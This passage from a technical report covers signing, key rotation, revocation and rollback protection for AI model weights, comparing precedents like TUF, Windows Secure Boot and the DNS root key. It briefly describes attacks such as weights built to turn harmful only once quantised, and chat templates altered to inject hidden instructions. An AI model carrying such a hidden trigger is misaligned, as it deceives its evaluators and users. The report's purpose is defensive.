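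The guidance also covers models that software modifies automatically, which FDA calls continuous learning. If that software runs on the device, there is no update file for the manufacturer to sign. The manufacturer can only sign, in advance, the program that makes the changes and the limits on that program. The device would then have to keep a protected record of each new set of weights.

### How an AI service differs

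In this comparison, the frequencies and sizes are rough and vary widely within each field.

| | Cars | Aircraft | Medical devices with a change plan | Large language model service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | Weeks to months | Months to years, but every 28 days for navigation data | Usually months | Weeks, or as often as several times a day |
| File size | Kilobytes to gigabytes | Kilobytes to hundreds of megabytes | Megabytes to gigabytes | Often hundreds of gigabytes |
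| Who approves | The carmaker, and the authority if the change affects type approval | The authority approves the design, and the airline approves loading | FDA approves the range, and the manufacturer approves each change within it | Usually the developer alone |
| Can the device refuse? | Yes, if a signature, hash or version is wrong | Yes, if the part is damaged or doesn't fit, and on some aircraft if a signature is wrong | FDA expects it to refuse unauthenticated software | Only if its loader checks signatures |
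| What happens on failure | The car restores the old version or enters a safe state | A mechanic reloads or restores the part before flight | It depends on the device, but a safe design keeps the old version | The server keeps its old weights, or other servers take over |

An AI service can check updates much more strictly than a carmaker can, because its servers are powerful, always connected and largely interchangeable. If one server rejects an update, the operator can take it out of service and send its work to another, whereas a car has only one brake controller. The operator can therefore have a server stop whenever it can't confirm that an update is valid. A model on a single machine in a factory or hospital has no other server to take over its work, so it needs a previous version to fall back on.

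The comparison with AI systems fails mainly because approval in these industries means certifying changes that are slow, small and testable. An airline can have an engineer consider every part because few arrive in a month. If new weights arrive several times a day, the holders of offline keys cannot gather for each one, and the nearest precedent is a change plan that sets limits in advance. A second copy of a one-megabyte image also takes little storage, while a second copy of a 140-gigabyte model takes another 140 gigabytes.

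Testing is the hardest part to carry over to language models. Engineers can write down what a brake controller must do and trace each requirement to a test, and the X-ray program has one task and a score that doctors can interpret. A language model answers questions on almost any subject, and retraining can change its behaviour in areas that the developer didn't mean to touch and has no test for. The developer can copy the signatures, separate repositories and change plan, but it has no equally complete list of tests to put in the plan. Its evaluators can sign that a release passed the tests they ran, which is a much narrower claim than an aviation authority makes when it approves a part.

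## Replacing keys, revoking signatures and refusing old versions

An organisation that signs updates for many years will eventually have to change its keys, withdraw something it shouldn't have signed, and stop machines from going back to flawed releases. Each of these jobs needs its own mechanism, though people often call all of them revocation.

| Job | Typical reason | What the machine has to learn |
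|---|---|---|
| Replacing a key | The key is near the end of its planned life | The new public key, before the old one stops signing |
| Revoking a key or a file | Someone stole the key, or a signed file turned out to be dangerous | That it must reject a signature it would otherwise accept |
| Refusing an old version | A newer release fixed a flaw | The oldest version it may still load |

If a developer starts signing with a new key but leaves the old one on its servers' lists of trusted keys, anyone who steals the old key can still sign weights that the servers will load. Revoking the old key prevents this. However, an attacker could still send the servers last month's flawed release, which the developer signed with the new key, and only a version check would stop the servers from loading it.

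### Handing over to a new key

In The Update Framework (TUF), the root file lists the keys for every role. To replace any of them, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file with the next version number. TUF requires signatures from a threshold of the root keys listed in the old file and a threshold of those listed in the new one. The old keys' signatures show that the right people authorised the change, and the new keys' signatures show that enough of the new holders have working private keys, so the owner can't lock itself out by listing keys that nobody can use.

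Suppose an operator installs root file 1 on a server and leaves the server in a warehouse while the developer changes its root keys three times. A key that appears in two successive root files can count towards the signature thresholds of both.

| Root file | Keys listed | Signatures required | Who signed it |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 2 | Installed with the server |
| 2 | A, D, E | 2 | A, B, D |
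| 3 | D, E, F, G, H | 3 | D, E, F |
| 4 | F, G, H, I, J | 3 | F, G, H |

File 4 has no key in common with file 1, so the server can't check it directly. It requests file 2 and finds two signatures from file 1's keys (A and B) and two from file 2's own keys (A and D). It saves file 2 as its trusted root and requests file 3, which has two signatures from file 2's keys (D and E) and three from its own. File 4 has three signatures from keys listed in both file 3 and file 4. The server then requests file 5, finds that it doesn't exist, and checks whether file 4 has expired. It ignores the expiry dates on files 2 and 3, because otherwise a machine that had been off for long enough could never catch up.

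The developer must therefore keep every root file available as long as any machine might need it. Retired keys also remain dangerous. An attacker who stole A and B after they were retired, and who controlled the warehouse server's connection, could sign a false file 2 that made the server trust the attacker's own keys. The developer should destroy retired private keys and put the latest root file in each new server image.

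Programmers have made mistakes in this procedure. According to Intruder, a security company, TUF's reference software before version 0.12 could trust a downloaded root file that had failed verification, which let an attacker on the network take over later updates. According to an Amazon advisory reproduced in Miggo's *CVE-2025-2885*, versions of Amazon's TUF client, tough, before 0.20.0 could trust content tied to a previous root. Developers of Sigstore, an open-source signing project, discussed a client that checked its stored timestamp before asking for a new root. The client wouldn't learn about a replaced key until that timestamp expired, even if the developer had replaced the key because it was stolen. Tests of a loader should include a badly signed root file, a root file with the wrong version number, and a new root file supplied while the loader's stored timestamp is still valid.

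Replacing a delegated key is simpler, because the delegating role signs a new list of keys. *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposed addition to TUF, would let a team change its own keys if a threshold of the old ones signed the change. This would save the offline key holders some work, but anyone who stole enough of a team's keys could replace the rest.

All of these methods fail if an attacker has enough root keys to meet the signing threshold, since the attacker can then sign a valid root file. The Update Framework says the owner must deliver new root keys by another route, and that it is safest to assume the attacker has already installed malware on the machines.

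### Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Microsoft is replacing keys on Windows PCs because the certificates that Secure Boot relies on, issued in 2011, expire during 2026. Nuno Costa, who directs Windows servicing at Microsoft, called the replacement "one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts across the Windows ecosystem" in Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices*.

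A PC's firmware keeps its keys in a hierarchy. The Platform Key (PK), which usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer, authorises changes to the Key Enrollment Keys (KEK). Any holder of a KEK can change two databases, db and dbx. The db database lists the certificates and hashes of software that may run before the operating system, and dbx lists those of software that is blocked. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives the expiry dates and replacements for Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates.

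| Expiring certificate | Stored in | What it signs | Expiry in 2026 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | KEK | Changes to db and dbx | 24 June | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | db | Other companies' boot loaders and option ROMs | 27 June | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 and Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | db | The Windows boot loader | 19 October | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

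An option ROM is firmware on an add-on card, such as a graphics card. Microsoft split the UEFI certificate in two so that a machine can accept option ROMs without also accepting every boot loader Microsoft has signed for other companies. An AI server that needs its GPU's firmware but starts only one operating system could use the split to trust fewer programs.

A PC that missed the June dates still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates, because its firmware doesn't reject a boot loader just because a certificate has expired. But it can no longer receive new revocations or fixes for the software that runs before Windows, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). Windows Latest (2026) reported that updates Microsoft signed before 24 June still install, but that Microsoft can't sign new revocations with the expired key, and a PC that has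 only the old KEK can't verify revocations signed with the new one.

These PCs therefore show no obvious sign of trouble as their protection steadily weakens, so their owners have little reason to act. Owners might also make things worse by turning Secure Boot off, which Microsoft warns against. In a reply to an administrator in May, Microsoft (2026) called the dates hard deadlines but said the procedure for installing the new certificates would stay the same afterwards.

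Microsoft began replacing the certificates in 2024. It depends on PC manufacturers, because adding a new KEK requires a signature made with the manufacturer's PK, and some PCs need new firmware first. Windows Latest found that "a meaningful number" of devices still had a warning status when the June deadline passed. Neither that report nor Microsoft's guidance gives the number of devices with the new certificates, so outsiders can't judge how complete the replacement is. In July Microsoft said it would continue installing the new certificates over the coming months.

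Some PCs will never get them. Dell isn't issuing firmware for platforms whose service life ended before 2026, and HP excludes commercial PCs from 2018 and earlier. The change has also broken some machines. HP admitted that firmware updates from April 2026 left some laptops and workstations stuck in a loop of prompts for disk-recovery keys, and Microsoft paused the rollout on combinations of hardware and firmware with known problems. According to Windows Report's *Windows Secure Boot Certificates Expire in 2026, Microsoft Warns of Update Risks*, resetting the firmware can leave a PC unable to start if the reset removes the 2023 certificate.

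Microsoft faces another deadline in 2027, with the opposite effect. The certificates that PCs use to authenticate the Windows Update servers expire on 17 May or 19 June, depending on the version of Windows. *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that unprepared PCs will lose access to Windows Update, which also delivers the replacement certificates. Supported PCs can recover if someone installs the required update by hand. An AI operator should likewise make sure its servers can receive a new root file from a disk or a second network, in case they miss a deadline.

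### The DNS root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Its records can carry signatures, and computers called resolvers check them. The trust anchor for these checks is the root key signing key, which ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages. On 11 October 2026, ICANN replaced KSK-2017, the key it made in 2016, with KSK-2024.

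IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the schedule. ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025, 21 months before using it. Many resolvers update their anchors automatically under the RFC 5011 standard, accepting a new key once they have seen it for 30 days in a list signed by the current key. The wait gives ICANN time to notice and react if a thief uses a stolen root key to introduce another. The old key, KSK-2017, stopped signing in October but remains a valid anchor until 11 January 2027. ICANN plans to publish it that day marked as revoked, so that resolvers stop trusting it, and to remove it from the root zone on 22 March.

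By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their anchors had adopted the new key, according to ICANN. On 15 October, ICANN announced that it had completed the switch as planned but was assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. JPRS, the registry for Japan's .jp domain, relayed the announcement in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The only previous change also went smoothly, but a year late. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) explains that ICANN postponed it from October 2017 because of confusing signals in the root server system, which it investigated before setting a new date.

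A resolver that missed the change can't validate new answers from the signed root, so its users may be unable to reach websites. Its operator will notice within days, unlike the owner of an unprepared Windows PC. But RFC 5011 has no equivalent of TUF's chain of old root files. A resolver that was off from 2024 until November 2026 never received a list signed by KSK-2017 that included KSK-2024, so it has to get the new anchor from a software update or the file that IANA publishes.

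ICANN intends to change the key about every three years and to publish each new key about two years before using it to sign. If ICANN has to replace the current key quickly, it will then have a spare that most resolvers already trust. Regular changes also keep the staff in practice and test the software. The first key was used for eight years and Microsoft's certificates lasted about fifteen, long enough for much of the equipment and many of the people involved to change.

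An AI operator has an advantage over both organisations because it can check which root file each server trusts through a signed attestation report. It should publish the new keys, wait until every server in service reports that it trusts them, and only then remove the old ones. The operator can take a server that doesn't report in time out of service until someone repairs it.

### Revoking a key or a file

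When a developer revokes a key, it invalidates every signature made with that key, including those on good releases, which it then has to sign again with another key. A record of past signatures, kept on a separate machine, shows which files these are. If the key was stolen, the developer can't safely tell servers to accept signatures dated before the theft, because the thief can write any date into a file. Revoking one file by its hash is less disruptive, and makes sense when the key is safe but the evaluators approved a model they shouldn't have.

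A machine can receive revocations as a list of what it must reject or a list of what it may accept. PCs use a reject list, called dbx. TUF uses an accept list, so a developer revokes a key or a file by signing a new list that leaves it out. If an attacker stops the newest dbx from reaching a PC, the PC will accept the revoked software indefinitely. TUF's lists expire, so a server cut off from updates eventually stops accepting anything new. For a fleet in a data centre, TUF's approach is clearly better. An offline machine in a hospital needs a longer expiry date, which would give an attacker longer to use a revoked file.

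### BlackLotus and the signed boot loader that stayed valid

BlackLotus, which researchers analysed in 2023, is malware that takes control of a PC before Windows starts. It exploits a flaw in the boot manager, the program that loads Windows. Microsoft released a corrected version of the boot manager in January 2022, but Windows Latest notes that BlackLotus still worked on fully patched Windows 11 PCs.

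The patch replaced the boot manager on each PC, but Microsoft had not revoked the old versions, and BlackLotus included one. An attacker with administrator access put the old boot manager on the disk and restarted the machine. The firmware ran it because it had a valid Microsoft signature and no entry in dbx. The malware then used the flaw to run its own code and switch off Windows security features.

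An intruder could bring back a flawed model release in the same way. Installing a corrected release protects a server only if the server also refuses the old one.

Microsoft was slow to revoke the old boot managers because recovery disks, backups and installation drives contained the same boot managers and would have stopped working. There were also too many vulnerable versions to list one by one, so Microsoft introduced a revocation of the whole Windows Production PCA 2011 certificate in stages, at first as an optional step. A PC needs the 2023 certificate and a new boot manager before it applies this revocation, or it won't start. An AI developer should also put the replacement in place first. If it removes a signing key before every server has a release signed with the new one, a server that restarts before it gets that release will have no model it is allowed to load.

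### When the list outgrows its storage

Firmware has little room for its revocation list, dbx. Each file blocked by hash takes 48 bytes, of which 32 are the hash and 16 identify who added the entry. In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the boot loader that most versions of Linux use. Many distributors had built and signed their own copies, and blocking them took about 150 hashes and three certificates. These entries used about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that PCs typically reserve for the list, so three such incidents would nearly fill it.

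Linux developers responded with Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which uses generation numbers instead of lists of files. Each boot program contains its component's name and generation number, and its signature covers both. The developers raise the number only when they fix a security flaw. If GRUB's generation goes from 3 to 4, a PC stores the rule that GRUB must be at least generation 4. That short rule blocks every older copy from every distributor.

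Shim, a small program that Microsoft signs for Linux distributors, reads the generation numbers and refuses components that are too old. The firmware doesn't check these numbers, and neither do copies of shim from before SBAT, so dbx still has to block those copies. Generation numbers are less precise than hashes. In August 2024, a Windows update raised the minimum generations on PCs, and some machines with both Windows and Linux could no longer start Linux.

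Storage is a smaller problem for weights. A developer that releases a model every five hours makes 1,752 releases a year, and a list of all their hashes would take about 56 kilobytes, a negligible amount on a server's disk. Generation numbers are still useful because a single number is easier to store in protected hardware and also blocks flawed releases that the developer forgot to list.

### Counters that only go up

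A machine can record the oldest version it will accept in fuses, where an attacker can't lower it. A fuse can go from 0 to 1 but not back, so the chip counts burned fuses, and 64 fuses can record only 64 increases. Ordinary binary wouldn't work because going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) means clearing a bit.

That is plenty for firmware that changes a few times a year, but not for a model that changes several times a day. If a developer releases new weights every five hours and burns one fuse for each release, the fuses last

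64 × 5 hours = 320 hours,

or 13 days and 8 hours. After that, the chip can't record any further increase, and an attacker can install any release that carries the final number. Caliptra's 128-bit field for firmware versions would last less than 27 days at this rate. Five years of such releases would need 8,760 fuses, without any spares for faulty ones.

The solution is to give each release two signed numbers. The release number r goes up every time. The security version s goes up only when the developer fixes a flaw that an attacker would want to bring back. If S is the number of burned fuses and R is the last release number that the server recorded in protected storage, the server accepts a release only when

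s ≥ S and r ≥ R.

The server allows r to equal R so that it can reload its current model after a restart. If six releases a year need a new security version, 64 fuses last more than ten years. An attacker who resets R can still roll the server back only as far as the last security fix.

Deciding which releases deserve a fuse is harder for weights than for firmware. A release clearly deserves one if it removes a backdoor or stops the model from revealing private training data, but not if it only slightly improves a mathematics score. Other cases are less clear because almost any retraining changes how a model responds to attempts to manipulate it. The developer should write down the criteria in advance and limit how many fuses it uses, since one a month would use up 64 in five years and four months.

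The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can hold R in a counter that software can increase but not decrease. Some flash storage also has a protected area that accepts a write only with a code made from a secret key, and counts writes so that nobody can replay an old one. With a release every five hours, R would change about 17,500 times in ten years, so a buyer should check how many writes the hardware can take. An attacker with physical access could replace the storage with a blank part. The loader should therefore treat a missing counter as an error, not as zero. On a rented virtual machine, the TPM is often software that the host could restore from an old copy, so a separate service should keep R and withhold the weights' decryption key from any server that reports an old release.

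A counter that never goes down also makes a fast-forward attack possible, in which someone with stolen keys signs a release with an enormous version number. Servers that accept it will treat every genuine release as old. TUF recovers by replacing the timestamp and snapshot keys, after which each client deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, along with their version numbers. A server with a protected record can store the root file's version beside the release number and compare the root version first. Release 1 under root file 4 then counts as newer than release 2,000,000,000 under root file 3. This recovery doesn't work with burned fuses, so the loader should burn at most one per update, and only when the holders of the root keys have signed the increase.

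### Going back on purpose

If release 41 starts giving garbled answers in Spanish an hour after it goes into service, the operator may want to go back to release 40. But the servers have recorded R = 41, so they will reject release 40 just as they would if an attacker had sent it.

If an operator needs to return to release 40, it is better for the developer to publish its weights again as release 42 than to provide a switch that turns off the version check, because an intruder with administrator access could use the switch too. TUF permits republishing old weights because its rollback check compares the version numbers of the signed lists, not the age of the files in them. If trainers, evaluators and release managers each sign their own statement, only the release managers have to sign again, with the new number. The other statements remain valid because the files and their hash are the same.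 Servers that kept the old files don't have to download 140 gigabytes again.

The decision is harder if release 41 also fixed a security flaw. Its security version may be 8, up from 7 for release 40, and the servers may already have burned the fuse that makes them refuse anything below 8. The developer could still sign release 40's weights with security version 8, and every server would load them, since the number is only the developer's claim. Fuses therefore stop outsiders, but not the developer, from bringing back the flaw. Any release re-signed this way should go through the emergency rule for urgent fixes.

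To make this situation less likely, the server can wait to burn the fuse until the new release has run without trouble for a set time, perhaps a day, although the flawed release can still be loaded during the wait. Before raising the security version, the developer can also test a fallback, such as an older model without the flaw, and sign it with the new number.

A hospital that can't reach the developer needs advance permission to return to an earlier release if something goes wrong. The developer could include a signed permit with each release. The permit sent with release 41, for example, would allow one named machine to return to release 40 until a certain date. An intruder could use the permit to force that return, so the developer should leave it out if release 40 has a flaw worth exploiting.

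## Signing a model and checking the signature

Most large models come as a directory of files. Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 gigabytes, so a 140-gigabyte model has at least seven, plus smaller files that the inference program needs. If the developer signs each file separately, an attacker can combine weights from one release with the configuration from another, and every signature will still be valid. If the developer signs a single archive, someone who wants only part of the model has to download and hash all of it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) raises both objections.

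The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format avoids both problems by putting one signature over a list of files. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer developed it with others at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The format works with any type of model file.

### From a directory to a signature file

The signing program hashes every file in the model's directory with SHA-256 or BLAKE2. It can hash large files in pieces to save time. It then writes the manifest, which pairs each file's path with its hash.

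Next, the program puts the manifest in an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. The statement contains the paths and hashes, along with a label identifying it as a model signature. The program signs the statement and places the statement and its signature in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). The signature covers the statement's exact bytes and a label for their format, so nobody can pass off a signature on one kind of document as a signature on another.

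Finally, the program wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificate. The program saves the bundle as a separate file, normally called model.sig, and leaves the model's files unchanged.

To verify the model, a program checks the signature on the statement, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the signed list. Red Hat tried this with a small model from IBM's Granite family. Verification succeeded, then failed after the testers deleted the model's configuration file. An added file should also cause a failure, which matters because in the diffusers flaw an extra file named None.py was enough to run an attacker's code.

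The library skips Git's own files by default, and users can tell it to skip others. The signature doesn't protect a skipped file, so the loader must never read one. If a server saves time by verifying only the files it plans to use, the loader must never read the unverified files either.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training and verifying the signature just before loading. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also recommends a second signature at publication, since an insider could alter the model between training and release. A developer who signs only at publication may sign the altered files.

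### Checking that the signer is the right one

An attacker can alter a model, make a new manifest and sign it with their own key. The signature will be valid and all the hashes will match. The verifier can detect the substitution only by checking whether the signer is the expected one.

The verifier can't rely on the bundle to learn which signer to expect, because an attacker may have written it. The simplest signing method puts the signer's public key in the bundle, and a verifier that used that key would accept a model signed by anyone. The OMS library therefore makes the user specify how to check the signer. Its documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, explains that verification has no sensible default. CoSAI recommends checking the signer against the organisation's policy before checking the files.

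Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises developers to publish the signer's identity where only trusted people can edit it, such as a project's README file. The README is a weak choice if it is on the same hub as a model's weights, because an intruder there could change both. The developer's own website is better for people downloading a model. A server should have the expected signer in its measured image or get it through The Update Framework (TUF).

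NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate from the company's NGC service, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace all three. A careful user would obtain the certificate once, compare its hash with that of a copy from another source and keep the certificate for later releases.

### Three ways to establish the signer

The first option is a raw key pair, with the public key already installed on the verifier. This is the easiest method to understand and needs no outside service, but the verifier needs some other way to learn about a replacement key. The private key can stay in an HSM, but Red Hat's version of the library limits HSM keys to three elliptic curves, according to its documentation, *Model Transparency*. None of them is quantum-resistant, so a developer who wants ML-DSA signatures would have to add them separately.

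With a certificate chain, the verifier needs only a certificate authority's root certificate, so the developer can replace its signing key without contacting every verifier. In the published examples, the user supplies a root certificate but no signer's name. If a company uses the same root to certify hundreds of employees, a model signed by any of them might pass verification. The company should use a separate certificate authority for model signers or also check the signer's name.

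Sigstore's method is often called keyless signing, although it does use a key. Its designers wanted to spare developers the work of guarding a key for years, and Google (2025) argues that the average developer wouldn't want to do that work. Suppose Alice signs a model this way:

1. Her computer creates a new key pair.
2. She logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which gives her computer a signed token confirming her identity.
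3. Her computer sends the token and public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to Alice's identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
5. Her computer signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log.

An automated build can also sign this way, using the identity of a particular workflow instead of a person's login. The certificate soon expires, but verifiers can still check the signature years later because the bundle contains evidence that Alice signed while the certificate was valid. The first version of Rekor supplied a signed timestamp for this purpose. Version 2 doesn't, so signers need a separate timestamp authority, according to NVIDIA.

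Anyone with an account at a supported provider can get a valid Sigstore signature. Sigstore therefore tells verifiers to specify which Sigstore service they trust, which identity provider the signer should have used, and which identity they expect at that provider. A verifier that checks only that the login came from GitHub will accept signatures from any of GitHub's millions of users. For an automated build, the identity can include the repository, workflow file and branch. A verifier that accepts any workflow in a company's account lets every project in that account sign models.

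| | Raw key | Certificate chain | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs in advance | The developer's public key | The authority's root certificate and a rule about who may sign | Sigstore's keys, the provider and the signer's identity |
| What the developer must protect | A long-lived private key | A private key and, with a private authority, the authority's key | A login account or build workflow |
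| Public record of each signing | No | Not by default | Yes |
| Checking without a network | Simple | Possible, but someone must deliver revocations | Possible with a saved bundle and Sigstore's keys |

Sigstore moves the risk from the developer's private key to the developer's login and the services behind it. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, someone who takes over a developer's account can sign anything that verifiers trust that developer to sign. Someone who controls the identity provider can sign as any of its users, and someone who controls Fulcio can sign as anybody. Sigstore recommends two-factor login but can't check whether an account uses it. It distributes its own keys through TUF and can replace those of a compromised service. The TUF root keys are kept offline by people at different organisations in different places.

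A raw public key in the measured image is the best choice for a machine without a network connection. Sigstore can also work there, since the bundle contains the certificate and the evidence from the log, but someone has to copy any changes to Sigstore's keys onto the machine. A developer that runs its own servers can also use raw keys and replace them using TUF. Sigstore suits public releases better, because people can recognise a company's name more easily than a key, and anyone can see what the company has signed.

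### What the public log can reveal

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't alter without being detected. Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree and signs the top hash. As with LMS keys, a short path of hashes proves that an entry belongs to the tree. In a log with a billion entries, the path has about 30 hashes, which take up 960 bytes with SHA-256.

Suppose an employee secretly signs an altered model with the company's Sigstore identity. If servers accept only models whose signatures are in Sigstore's public log, the employee has to record the signature there, where the company can see that it didn't plan it. Someone who stole an ordinary signing key could sign the model and send it to one victim without leaving any public trace.

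The log doesn't block the altered model, because its operator has no way of knowing which signings the company intended. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that a log loses much of its security value if nobody monitors it. The company has to watch the log for entries under its own identity and compare each one with its release records. Sigstore offers the program rekor-monitor for this, and Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* gives an example that runs every hour. A server could load the altered model before the next run. If a release isn't urgent, the server could wait until its log entry is several hours old, which would give the company time to notice an altered model and revoke it.

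Someone also has to watch the log itself, because a dishonest operator could show one version to the victim and another to the company. Independent monitors can detect this by comparing the signed top hashes they receive and checking that every earlier entry is still there.

A model developer should test its monitoring before relying on it, which it can do by signing a harmless test model and seeing whether an alert arrives. According to Sigstore's documentation, rekor-monitor finds identities in only one type of log entry, the default for general file signing, and OMS signatures may appear as another type. Rekor version 2 has no search index, so a monitor has to read through the entries. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* warns against building the log's address into software that is hard to update, because Sigstore will replace the log with new instances.

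Public logging makes it harder for developers to keep a release quiet, since each entry contains the signer's certificate and a hash. Competitors could see when a laboratory signed something, but not the weights. A laboratory can run a private Sigstore service, but then it needs someone independent to watch the log, because an insider who controls the service could otherwise hide a signing.

### What belongs in the manifest

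The signature should cover the weights, tokenizer, configuration, chat template and any code that comes with the model, because all of them can affect what the model does. The tokenizer converts text into the numbers that the model processes, and the configuration describes the model's structure. The chat template arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. An attacker who changed the template could add hidden instructions to every conversation without touching the weights.

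An update also needs information that lets a server reject an old release or one meant for another machine. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes an optional section for this information but lists support for it as still to come.

| Contents | Why the loader needs it | Does OMS provide it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | To detect altered numbers | Yes |
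| Tokenizer, configuration and chat template | To detect changes in how the model runs or reads its input | Yes, if they are in the signed directory |
| Code | To refuse unapproved programs | Yes, if it is in the directory, but not if the loader fetches it from elsewhere |
| Version | To refuse old releases | No standard field |
| Expiry date | To stop accepting an outdated release | No standard field |
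| Hash of the base model | To pair an adapter with the right weights | No standard field |
| Evaluation record | To confirm that evaluators tested these files | No standard field |
| Intended hardware or machines | To refuse a release meant for another system | No standard field |

Until support arrives, a developer can put the missing information in an ordinary file in the model's directory, such as release.json. OMS will hash and sign it like any other file. The loader must verify the signature before reading release.json, then enforce the file's contents itself, because the OMS library doesn't interpret them. If the developer already uses TUF, the version and expiry date can stay in TUF's metadata, since a second copy in release.json might differ from the first.

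The evaluation record has to stay outside the directory, because adding it would change the manifest it describes. The evaluators' separate signed statement can serve as this record. An ordinary OMS check confirms only one signer, so the loader has to count the signatures itself if the approval needs several.

### Quantised copies and adapters

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. Reducing 16-bit weights to 4 bits shrinks a 140-gigabyte model to roughly 35 gigabytes. Quantisation changes every weights file, so the original signature no longer matches. CoSAI recommends a new signature for each derived model, whether it was made by quantisation, further training or another method.

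The new signature shows who released the smaller model, but not whether it was made from the original. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record that would link the two. The record would contain the hashes of both models, the quantisation tool's name and hash, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. A verifier would reject the smaller model if the errors were unusually large. The draft was one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an agreed standard, and it expired on 2 October 2026.

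Error limits could catch someone who crudely edited the weights during quantisation. They are less useful against an attack that Sharif also mentions, in which a model behaves well at full precision but harmfully once quantised. An attacker can choose the original weights so that normal rounding triggers the harmful behaviour, and the errors may then look normal. If the quantisation tool always gives the same output for the same input, a second person can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This would confirm where the copy came from but wouldn't detect harmful behaviour hidden in the original weights, which is another reason for the evaluators to test the quantised copy itself.

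An adapter's files can be intact even when the adapter is loaded onto the wrong base model. Adapter configurations commonly identify the base model by name, and the same name may later refer to different weights. An adapter that a hospital tested with release 41 could behave differently with release 42.

The adapter's signed directory should therefore contain the hash of its base model's manifest. If B is the manifest of the loaded base and b is the hash in the adapter's signed record, the loader accepts the pair only when both models have valid signatures from the expected signers and

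H(B) = b.

The OMS library can reduce a model directory to a single hash, which could serve as b if the signer and loader skip the same files. With this rule, every adapter stops working when the base changes, until someone tests it with the new base and signs it again. A developer with hundreds of customer adapters would have to retest and re-sign them all before switching servers to release 42, or keep release 41 running for customers whose adapters aren't ready. The signed list of approved combinations should also cover any adapters that a server loads together.

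CoSAI describes three maturity levels for model signing. The first protects a model's files, the second links signed models to the ones they came from, and the third adds detailed claims that software can check against a policy. OMS currently provides only the first, so developers have to build the second themselves to sign adapters safely.

### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can look for a "Signed" badge on a model's page or list signed versions from the command line. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature doesn't rule out earlier tampering. For example, a 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has the badge. A valid signature on it shows that NVIDIA published those files, but assurance from Meta would require Meta's own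 signature.

Developers upload models to hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote that neither hub showed whether an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposed that hubs verify signatures on upload and display the result. HiddenLayer later wrote that Google, which owns Kaggle, was prototyping model signing, but it isn't clear whether Kaggle now checks signatures.

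Developers can upload a signature file with the model without waiting for the hubs. IBM does this for some of its open-weight Granite models. IBM's *Signature verification* gives the email address and identity provider that users should expect, but describes model signing as experimental and subject to breaking changes. Server operators can automate the check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates model signatures on Kubernetes, the cluster-management system on which KServe runs.

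No one seems to have published a measurement of how many models are signed. The closest figure is for commits, which are recorded changes to software projects. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined about 5.9 billion commits and found signatures on 17.59%. Only 0.02% of the signed commits used certificates of the kind Sigstore issues. Most used PGP, a much older system based on long-lived keys. Model developers may behave differently, but these figures suggest that a good signing tool doesn't become widely used just because it is available.

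After the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face said it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. For public models, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering, and it didn't explain how it had checked. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach summarises later findings that no unauthorised change shipped through the company's software supply chain and that the machines it examined had not written to its database. He cautions that these findings cover only what the company reviewed.

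A hub can check for tampering by comparing its stored files with the hashes in its version history. This works only if an intruder couldn't also change the history, so a copy of the hashes kept outside the hub would be stronger evidence. For a signed Granite model, users could verify the signature on their own computers, using the signer's identity listed on IBM's website.

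## Checking weight files of hundreds of gigabytes

When a server verifies a signed model, nearly all the work is hashing the weights. *Sentry*, a paper on authenticating datasets and models, reports tests in which signing a record containing one model's hash took about 9 milliseconds, while hashing an 8.6-gigabyte model on a CPU took up to 26 seconds.

Suppose a model has one trillion weights of 16 bits, or two bytes, each. They take up 2 terabytes, and a processor core that hashes 2 gigabytes a second needs

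2,000 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 1,000 seconds,

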